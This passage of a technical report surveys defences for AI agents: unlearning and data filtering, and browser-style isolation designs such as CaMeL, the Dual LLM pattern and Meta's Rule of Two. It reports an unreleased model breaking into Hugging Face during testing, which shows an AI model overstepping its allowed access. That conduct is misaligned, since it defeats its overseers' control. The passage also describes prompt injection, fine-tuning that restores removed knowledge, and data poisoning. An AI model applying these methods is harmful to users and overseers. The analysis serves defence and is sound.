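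In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a developer can misjudge its own model while testing it, a software company that buys access to a model is unlikely to judge it any better.

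Tests can also miss abilities for mundane reasons. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason before answering. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a new model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research, and it described the necessary judgments as more subjective than it would like.

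One reply is to score permissions instead of abilities. The assistant can send email from the manager's address, so it gets the highest damage value however well it writes. A more capable model could defraud more of the firm's customers, but only through the same five tools. The original metric treats root the same way, giving it a score that doesn't depend on how inventive the attacker is.

The reply works only if the model can't get around its permissions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. A capable model can also do more with a permission than its label suggests. For example, a model with Astra's abilities might be able to attack a badly protected website by requesting carefully chosen addresses through the assistant's web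 tool, which looks like the least dangerous of the five. An analyst should therefore review the damage values whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the tools stay the same.

Developers can also act before they are certain. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra and slowed its work on the model. Further tests led to the "Critical" rating less than four weeks later, so in this case the caution was justified. It also required OpenAI to pause about two weeks of training and add monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. The monitoring examines every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The software company couldn't run such monitoring inside a commercial model, but it could give any new tool the highest damage value until someone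 has examined it.

Another option is to test the model at regular intervals and require it to be far enough below the threshold each time that it can't cross it before the next test. Anthropic's early policy mentioned a margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but the 2024 review acknowledged that the company's methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. The same review lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because hurried tests were less thorough. Testing the model on a schedule also doesn't cover new tools that customers connect between tests.

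OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as other safety-critical industries do, before continuing any training run of this kind. OpenAI doubts that these arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds new complexity.

These replies are much stronger for damage done through tools than through words. A building firm can roughly cap its losses by limiting what the mailbox contains and what the mail account can do. A developer that offers a general model to the public has no such cap on what users might learn from it, and can only estimate the damage from tests that may have missed something.

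## Whether removing capabilities reduces the attack surface

If nobody can be sure how much damage a model could do, its developer can try to remove its most dangerous abilities. Software engineers have long deleted features that a system doesn't need, and several studies have measured how much this helps. A language model's abilities are harder to delete because they aren't implemented in separate code.

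### Deleting features from Linux and Firefox

The companies that distribute Linux don't know what each owner will do with it, so they switch on almost every feature of its kernel. An administrator could turn off the unneeded ones, but would have to work through more than 11,000 configuration options. *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that removes unneeded features automatically. It records which kernel functions a machine calls during its normal work, then compiles a kernel with only the features the machine needs. For a web server, about ten minutes of recording was enough. The tailored kernel needed 1,121 source files, compared with 8,670 for the standard Ubuntu kernel.

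Kurmus and colleagues measured both kernels' attack surfaces for an attacker who controls an ordinary program on the machine. They traced all calls in a call graph from the functions this attacker can call directly, stopping at functions that check for a permission the attacker lacks. They separately counted the whole kernel for an attacker who can reach any part of it.

| Attacker | What they counted | Standard kernel | Tailored kernel |
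|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach any part of the kernel | Lines of code | 6,080,858 | 895,513 |
| | Functions with recent known vulnerabilities | 848 | 338 |
| Controls an ordinary program | Lines of code | 2,403,022 | 425,361 |
| | Functions with recent known vulnerabilities | 485 | 203 |

The number of lines of code fell by more than 80 percent for both attackers, but the number of functions with known vulnerabilities fell by only about 60 percent. Kurmus and colleagues suspect this is because a tailored kernel has to keep popular code, which people test and audit more, so more of its flaws are on record. An individual case is easier to interpret than these totals, as with the locked-down Windows machines that escaped Code Red. An exploit published in 2010 gave local users higher privileges through a rarely used type of network socket, which the tailored kernels left out.

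The tailored kernels ran about as fast as the standard one. But the method assumes the machine has a fixed job, and an attacker still has 425,361 lines of code to search.

A web browser has no fixed set of features that it needs, because each website may use different ones. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) therefore compared each feature's benefit with its risk. They grouped the features Firefox offers to websites into 74 published standards, then turned off one standard at a time while two people visited sites that used it and noted what broke. For more than 60 percent of the standards, the visitors noticed no difference. Fewer than 1 percent of sites needed WebGL, which draws 3D graphics, but it had been involved in 22 serious vulnerabilities since 2010.

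Snyder and colleagues then tested two restricted versions of the browser.

| | 15 standards blocked | 45 standards blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Past vulnerabilities avoided (%) | 52.0 | 71.9 |
| Code specific to one standard avoided (%) | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Popular sites that broke (%) | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Less popular sites that broke (%) | 3.9 | 11.6 |

Tripling the number of blocked standards added about 20 percentage points to the share of past vulnerabilities avoided, but it more than doubled the share of popular sites that broke. The testers spent only a minute on each site and didn't log in, so regular users would probably notice more problems. Searching for and watching videos on YouTube, for example, required three of the blocked standards.

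For safety, the researchers left one standard on, the one for cryptography. Their tool replaces a blocked function with a stand-in so that the page keeps running. Blocking cryptography would have removed a protection, because a page that asked for a random number to secure a message could have received an empty value.

### How deletion can help an attacker

Deleting code can also create new opportunities for attackers. An attacker who has found a memory flaw often can't insert their own code, but can make the program jump between short fragments of its existing code, which security researchers call gadgets. Makers of debloating tools, which remove unneeded code, often cite a lower gadget count as evidence of better security.

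Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, tested whether removing capabilities reduces the attack surface, using 21 reduced versions of 13 programs and libraries. The number of gadgets (code snippets an attacker can chain into an exploit) fell in every case. But at least 35 percent of the ordinary gadgets in each reduced version were new, and in 12 of the 21 versions most were new.

The new gadgets come from the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. When Brown and Pande deleted eight lines from a function in libcurl, a library for transferring files, the compiler merged three blocks of instructions into one and put them in a different order. This removed one gadget and created two. The most heavily reduced version of libcurl had 40 percent fewer gadgets than the original, but they could perform 10 of the 11 kinds of operation that a practical attack needs,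 up from 9. In four of the 21 cases, reduction let the gadgets perform more kinds of operation.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) measures how useful a program's gadgets are to an attacker, and a reduced program can score worse than the original. This doesn't contradict Manadhata and Wing's theorem that a smaller attack surface can't allow new attacks, because the theorem requires everything else to stay equal, and the compiler changes the code that is left. An attacker still needs a flaw to start from, and deleting code removes some flaws. It also moves most of the old gadgets, so an exploit written for the original program will often fail on the reduced one. The results are therefore a poor reason to keep unneeded code, though they do cast doubt on gadget counts.

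### Four ways to remove an ability from an AI system

Developers describe several quite different operations as removing a capability.

| Operation | What the developer changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Taking away a tool | The harness | All the model's knowledge and habits |
| Refusal training | The weights, so that the model declines certain requests | The knowledge |
| Unlearning | The weights, so that the model can't use certain knowledge | Much of the knowledge, in a form that retraining can recover |
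| Data filtering | The text the model learns from | Whatever the model can work out from other text |

Only removing a tool counts as deletion in the software sense. If the software company deletes the email assistant's sending tool, a hostile email may still cause the model to call that tool, but the harness has no such function to run. This holds for all 10<sup>60,000</sup> possible attachments, and a developer can confirm it by reading the code.

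The worst thing left on the damage scale is reading the mailbox, with a value of 3 instead of 5. The assistant's total falls from 19.33 to

3 × (3 + 2/3 + 1/5) = 11.6

This is a reduction of 40 percent. The largest single score also falls, from 5 to 3, while removing web access didn't lower it. If strangers can write to the saved notes through a web page, the total is 13.6 instead of 22.67.

All six entry points are still open, so a stranger can reach the model as before. Deleting the tool closes one exit point, outgoing mail, but an attacker can still use the web tool to send stolen figures out in a web address. The value of 3 is therefore probably too low unless the company also restricts the web tool. The change also makes more work for the manager, who has to copy each reply into an email and send it.

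Refusal training is a much weaker form of removal. The model learns to decline requests it could still carry out, and an attacker can try to overcome its refusals with a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to make it comply.

A method's name doesn't always show whether it removes knowledge from a model or teaches the model to refuse. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut one small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4 percent. But the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent, and the paper concludes that the method mainly taught the model to refuse. Someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to choose between them.

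### How one unlearning method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of hazardous knowledge, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover related knowledge that a weapon maker would probably need, but don't ask how to build a weapon. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

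Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. Later layers use these numbers to interpret the text. RMU changes the model's weights so that the hidden states for hazardous text become meaningless, while those for other text stay nearly the same.

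The developer first chooses one layer and a random direction, u, that never changes. Training then reduces the sum of two penalties:

loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h − h<sub>old</sub>‖²

Here h is a token's current hidden state and h<sub>old</sub> is its hidden state before unlearning. The first penalty grows as a hazardous token's hidden state gets farther from c·u. Training therefore pulls the hidden states of all hazardous tokens toward the same arbitrary point, so later layers receive little information about what those tokens meant. The second penalty grows as an ordinary token's hidden state moves away from h<sub>old</sub>. The developer sets c, which controls how far to push hazardous tokens, and α, which controls how strongly to protect ordinary ones.

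RMU does well on tests run immediately after it is applied. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to Intern-S2, an open model, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.4 to 37.4 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 85.0 to 84.3 percent.

### Whether the knowledge returns

A low score on a test of the targeted knowledge could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the weights but no longer accessible. Researchers can distinguish the two by briefly retraining the model. If the model recovers knowledge that the new examples don't contain, that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

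Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked models that had been trained to unlearn the WMDP material. Fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the fine-tuning must have undone the disturbance that kept the model from using what it already knew.

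Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88 percent of the models' accuracy before unlearning with every unlearning method they evaluated, including RMU.

Unlearned knowledge can return even if nobody is trying to recover it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Intern-S2 model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. Its score on the hazardous biology questions rose from 37.4 to 82.0 percent, almost as high as before unlearning. A company that downloaded the model and trained it to answer customer emails could restore the knowledge without noticing.

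These results matter most for models whose weights anyone can download. Users who can only chat with a model can't retrain it, so unlearning may still make a commercial service harder to attack. This protection is weaker if the provider also lets users fine-tune the model.

Like deleting code, unlearning can give an attacker new opportunities. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks in which someone poisons the training data so that a later request to delete some of it activates a hidden behavior. In other attacks, someone compares the model before and after unlearning to reconstruct the deleted data. Neither kind threatens every model, because the first requires influence over the training data and a deletion request, and the second requires access to both versions of the model. But a supplier that lets outsiders request deletions adds an entry point.

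### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If removing knowledge after training is unreliable, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

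The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strict version discarded the rest, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. For the final phase, a looser version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

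Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues first removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions about hazardous subjects, with no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also held up much better under retraining. They remained substantially resistant after the researchers fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge, presumably because the models had never learned it.

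This barrier is still modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good training text to be harder. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, even though they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge.

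Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on a research paper's summary. With the summary in the context window, the filtered models answered well. Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the models resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

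Filtering training data leaves every route into the context window open, which is its most important limit for an attack-surface analysis. An assistant with a web tool can look up what its developer kept out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker gains less from this if they could find the same page on their own. However, the assistant might still explain a page that the attacker couldn't understand alone.

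### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents from the training data can discard a lot of useful text and still miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the models' knowledge of biology.

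After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, reducing performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

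Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to retrain the models to match an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU. The difference grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

One worry is that a model can't refuse dangerous requests in a subject it knows nothing about. In a test after refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. But it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so it had probably only learned to recognize unfamiliar words. A developer would have trouble getting it to refuse questions on one branch and answer questions on another.

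### Knowledge in removable parts of a network

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps. If a vaccine laboratory needs virology and an email assistant doesn't, the developer has to train two models. Researchers have tried to avoid this by confining each dangerous subject to a part of the network that the developer can switch off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which text on a dangerous subject can change only certain weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

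In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to several subjects in one model. They added four small modules to every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, a virology paper switches on the virology module and always changes that module's weights, but it changes the shared weights only half the time. The developer can later serve the same model with any combination of modules.

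Removing a module from a neural network resembles the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions it needs. No prompt can switch on a module that the supplier has left out. But the weights shared across the network were trained on the same data as the module, so removing a virology module, for example, can leave some knowledge of virology in the network.

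In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off modules worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each user, and training took a fifth of the computing power. Switching off modules worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels. In that case, the modular model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lack as an ordinary model trained with 60 percent of the computing power. The filtered model did as well as one trained with 85 percent. Roland and colleagues think that unlabeled virology papers still mostly change the virology module, because it has already specialized in that subject.

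Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to models that have finished their main training. Many newer models divide each layer into small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer and trained the router to send hazardous text to these new experts and all other text elsewhere. They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to disrupt the hazardous knowledge that remained.

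The results for Qwen3.5, another open model, depend on who does the later fine-tuning. The table gives the model's score on the WMDP biology questions before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Version | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Experts deleted, then fine-tuned | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 |

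Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, in which the extra experts absorb most of what the model relearns, so deleting them removes it. But only the developer has those experts. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them, so the 63.0 percent in the row above is a better guide to what could happen after release. That is well below the 78.3 percent for RMU alone, but far above the score from always picking the longest answer.

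Deleting the extra experts by itself also removed less capability than the method's name suggests. The model still scored 62.9 percent after the deletion and before the RMU step.

### Abilities that overlap

Removing the sound drivers from a web server shouldn't affect how well it serves pages. In a neural network, the same weights support many abilities, so removing one ability can affect others. Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Intern-S2 by deleting experts and applying RMU. The model then scored 68.2 percent on ten ordinary biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8 percent after a comparable RMU treatment alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by one point.

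Removing one capability can also weaken others that seem unrelated. Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from Google's Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score back to 69.9 percent.

Overlap also makes it hard to remove an ability completely. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A capable model can also combine individually harmless facts. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with that needed to make a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

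Removing knowledge from a model doesn't change its formal attack surface, because it closes no entry point. If the removal works, it lowers the damage potential. A developer can confirm that a tool has been deleted by reading the code, but can only check whether knowledge has been removed by testing the model. Even if one test fails to recover the knowledge, a better test might succeed.

### Where removal may be enough

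Removal works best for knowledge that is precise and rare. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for specialized science because the relevant facts appear in only a small share of documents. It is much less effective for general tendencies, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn from all kinds of text.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can be worthwhile even if the removal is imperfect. Suppose someone without scientific training wants help making a dangerous pathogen. If the model has never learned the crucial steps, a jailbreak can't make it explain them. The attacker would have to find the right papers or assemble a training set, and someone able to do that needs the model less. Since a single success could kill thousands of people, a barrier that stops only amateurs could justify making the model slightly weaker.

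The argument for removing capabilities is less convincing for cybersecurity. An agent that can read a large program, find ordinary mistakes and fix them already has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. A filter could remove articles about known attacks, but removing the underlying skill would make the model a worse programmer.

Removing knowledge from the email assistant would barely reduce its attack surface. A stranger who wants the firm's quotes needs the model to read a mailbox, follow an instruction and write a plausible message, which are the abilities the manager is paying for.

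## Isolating untrusted content, as web browsers do

The manager needs the email assistant's dangerous abilities, so the software company can't delete them. But it can limit which text can influence them. Web browsers have had a similar problem for decades. Almost every page contains programs written by strangers, and a browser has to run them without letting one site read the user's mail on another.

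### How browsers keep websites apart

Browsers identify the source of a page by its origin, which is the scheme, host and port in its web address (for example https, mail.example.com and 443). Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin generally can't read another origin's data. A news site can embed a mail site's page in a frame, but the news site's scripts can't read the messages on that page.

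In the late 1990s, browsers enforced this rule inside a single process, which is a running program with its own area of memory. The conference talk *Site Isolation* (Oskov and Reis, 2019) describes how this changed. By the late 2000s, browsers had split the work among several processes. Renderer processes drew the pages and ran their scripts inside a sandbox, where the operating system denied them most access to the computer. A separate browser process with more privilege handled files, passwords and network connections.

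The sandbox made it harder for a malicious page to install malware, but it did little to protect other websites. One renderer process could hold a malicious page and the user's email in the same memory, separated only by the renderer's own checks.

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, the research paper on the design, describe how Google's Chrome closed this gap:

1. The browser process works out which site a page belongs to from its address.
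2. It loads the page in a renderer process that it has locked to that site. If the page contains a frame from another site, the frame gets a different process, although the user still sees one page.
3. When a renderer asks for a cookie or a saved password, the browser process checks the request against the lock.
4. Before a file reaches the renderer, a more privileged process filters out most sensitive data from other sites.

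The design assumes that an attacker may already control the renderer. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, lists what such an attacker can do, including forging messages to the browser process. The browser process therefore relies on its own record of which site a renderer is showing and ignores what the renderer reports. Chromium's guidance is that developers should "assume all other processes are already compromised."

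Two attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown, made work on Site Isolation more urgent in 2018. They let a script infer the contents of memory it shouldn't be able to read, even if the browser has no bugs. Developers couldn't find and fix every way of doing this, but Site Isolation moved other sites' data out of the process whose memory the script could most easily read.

Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. It raised the median number of renderer processes from 4.4 to 6.2 and total memory use by 9 to 13 percent, while pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to start appearing. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop, but Chrome 77 for Android covered only sites that users log into. Firefox began rolling out its own version in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021).

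Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy. Site Isolation limits the damage from such bugs even before anyone finds them. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before Site Isolation's release and two in the six months after, and Site Isolation already protected against those last two.

Chrome leaves some gaps to stay compatible with existing websites. It isolates whole sites instead of origins, so two addresses under example.com can share a process. In up to 13.4 percent of page loads, the page changes its origin while running, and stricter isolation could have broken those pages. Pages also routinely include images from other sites, so Site Isolation doesn't protect images.

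### Chromium's Rule of 2

Browser developers also have to decide where new code should run. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, allows a piece of code at most two of these three properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its programming language allows memory errors, as C++ does.
- It runs with high privilege.

Input counts as untrustworthy if it comes from a stranger or is hard to parse. A developer who needs to handle such input can write the code in a safer language, run it in a sandbox, or verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company.

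Another solution is to convert the input into a simpler format. Code that reads PNG images has had many memory errors, so a sandboxed process can decode the image and pass on only the raw pixels. A malicious image might take over the sandboxed process and make it send the wrong pixels, but the privileged process still reads only a list of colors and a size. This applies language-theoretic security in practice.

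Chromium has not always followed the rule. Its network process on Windows violated all three conditions when the project wrote its guidance. Another Chromium document calls the network service "a large, soft target", but splitting it up by site would greatly increase the number of processes. According to the same document, the rule sometimes prevents developers from shipping features.

### What an agent does to these boundaries

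An agent that drives a browser reads pages from several sites into one context window, then clicks and types while logged in to the user's accounts. The browser still runs the sites in separate processes, but the model can carry text from one site to another.

A Reddit comment made Perplexity's Comet fetch a login code from the user's mailbox and post it in a reply. The user was allowed to read the mail and post the reply, so the attack didn't exploit a flaw in the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control as effectively a way around Site Isolation.

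Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, explains that the distinction between types of page element is lost when an agent receives a page as a screenshot or plain text. In a browser, a button can send a request but a paragraph can't, whatever its words are. Once the harness has turned the page into text for a model, an advertisement and the shop's checkout button are both just words. Browsers also allow some operations only after a person has clicked, but an agent can also produce those clicks.

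Applying the same-origin policy to an agent doesn't stop attacks that stay within one origin, and it can interrupt harmless tasks. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard, a defense that requests approval when an agent sends data from one origin to another. In one attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's secret recovery address into their public profile. The data stayed within one origin, so SOPGuard didn't request approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In a harmless task that required checking a price on another site, SOPGuard requested approval in every run.

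### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes the nearest counterpart to a renderer and a browser process, pairing a quarantined model that can't use tools with a privileged model that can. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model receives only this request and instructs the controller to fetch the message. The controller stores the message under a name such as VAR1 and passes only the name to the privileged model, which then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model reads the message and writes the summary. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the manager, without passing the text of the message or the summary to the privileged model.

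The controller enforces this separation for any email. A hidden instruction to save a note would reach only the quarantined model, which has no note-saving tool. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken over the quarantined model, just as a browser's design assumes that the renderer may be compromised. It still trusts the privileged model, even though a model can misbehave without an attacker.

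The summary can still be false. Willison also points out that a quarantined model's output could persuade the user to copy secret data to another site. If the privileged model needs information about the email, Willison allows the controller to pass on an answer, such as "invoice" or "complaint", after checking that it is on a fixed list. This keeps hostile sentences out, but an attacker can still influence which answer the privileged model receives.

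A similar browser defense, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), lets its quarantined model return only restricted values, such as whole numbers or choices from a list. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra completed about 43 percent of ordinary tasks with UCM and 88 percent without a defense. UCM stopped all the attacks that used hostile instructions, but attacks that used false data still succeeded in 43 to 63 percent of trials, depending on the model. These success rates are rough because only six attack scenarios used false data.

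Willison called the two-model solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake can let untrusted text through.

### CaMeL's plans and labels

Separating the models protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to those tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from Google DeepMind in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it follows the right plan.

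Google DeepMind's CaMeL therefore also controls where data may go. If the building firm used it for the supplier's quote, the process would look like this:

1. The planning model reads the manager's request and writes a short program. The program opens the quote, fetches the price list, asks the quarantined model for the differences and sends them to the supplier.
2. An interpreter, made of ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
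3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. The list of differences inherits the labels of both the quote and the price list.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted recipients.
5. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can ask the manager for approval.

The quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, can't send instructions back to the planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not control which steps run. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to accept the quote if the prices match. The quarantined model compares the prices, so the supplier's text may determine whether the assistant accepts the quote.

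Several papers evaluate CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the available tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

Isolation works less well when the attacker supplies false data instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time without a defense. CaMeL's separation of models lowered this to 25.0 percent, and adding its data policies lowered it only to 23.1 percent. Some attacks imitated the markers between records, which led the quarantined model to extract the wrong value. A supplier could try this by writing an email that appears to contain a second message from the firm's owner.

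*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness than *Can CaMeLs Talk?* does. In its tests, CaMeL's policies blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The two papers' usefulness results may differ because they tested different policies or models, so a buyer should ask for results obtained with the policies the product will use.

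The same tests showed a way around the separation of models when the policies were off. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop that could call each tool as the file's instructions directed, which gave the file's author the control that CaMeL was supposed to withhold.

Payments are difficult for any such design. If the manager asks the assistant to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. The labels correctly show that the number came from outside, but they can't show whether it is the supplier's real account. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, including a payment ordered by a document.

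### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Chromium's rule to agents. Within one session, an agent that runs without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- A: It processes untrustworthy input.
- B: It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant has all three. The software company could remove any one of them.

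| Properties kept | Change to the assistant | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads only trusted sources | Help with the 60 outside messages a day, and with public web pages |
| A and C | Has no access to the mailbox or other private data | Almost everything an email assistant is for |
| A and B | Needs approval before it sends anything | Replies that go out unattended |

Ordinary code can enforce all three versions once someone has decided which sources to trust. The last version looks the most practical, but the company has to restrict the note-saving and web-request tools as well as the send button. Saving a note changes something, and requesting a web address communicates with the outside.

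Chromium's rule is easier to follow than Meta's. A developer can rewrite an image decoder in a safe language without users noticing, but removing any of Meta's three properties takes away something an agent's user may want. Meta acknowledges that some valuable tasks need all three and that people may approve requests without reading them. Meta's rule is a design guide and comes with no measurements of attacks or completed tasks.

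### Limits on where a browser agent can go

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which sites an agent can use for a task. The agent can only read content from origins in the read-only set, but it can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. The browser can hide a frame from the model if the frame's origin isn't in either set, so an unrelated advertisement can't influence the agent.

Code keeps track of the sets, but deciding which sites are relevant takes judgment, so a separate Gemini model checks whether each new site the agent tries to visit fits the user's request. A related model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes. Neither model sees the web pages, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach them directly. But they also have less information, and they can wrongly approve an action that looks reasonable.

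Other checks in Chrome don't depend on a model. Code restricts the web addresses the model can generate to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address. Code also requires confirmation before the agent visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks. The first release simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. Parker expects Google to adjust the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. He gives no figures for blocked attacks or lost tasks.

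A list of sites is too coarse for many tasks. An agent that may use a shop's website to compare prices shouldn't necessarily be able to place an order there. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore controls the individual requests that the browser sends to a website. The paper argues that rules about clicks don't work, because a click at the same spot could open an email or delete it. A request has a definite meaning, such as adding a login key to an account, whichever button the agent uses.

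With ceLLMate, a website's developer publishes an "agent sitemap" that explains what each type of request does. A policy might then allow Amazon orders only below $50, and ordinary code would block the rest. A model chooses the policy from the user's description of the task, with more than 94 percent accuracy in tests. A wrong choice can block useful actions or permit dangerous ones. The checks made tasks take 7.25 to 15 percent longer.

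ceLLMate blocked the attacks in an existing benchmark, but it doesn't track why the agent makes a request. A hostile product review could still persuade an agent to order the wrong item for $49.

### How SPIDES tracks influence

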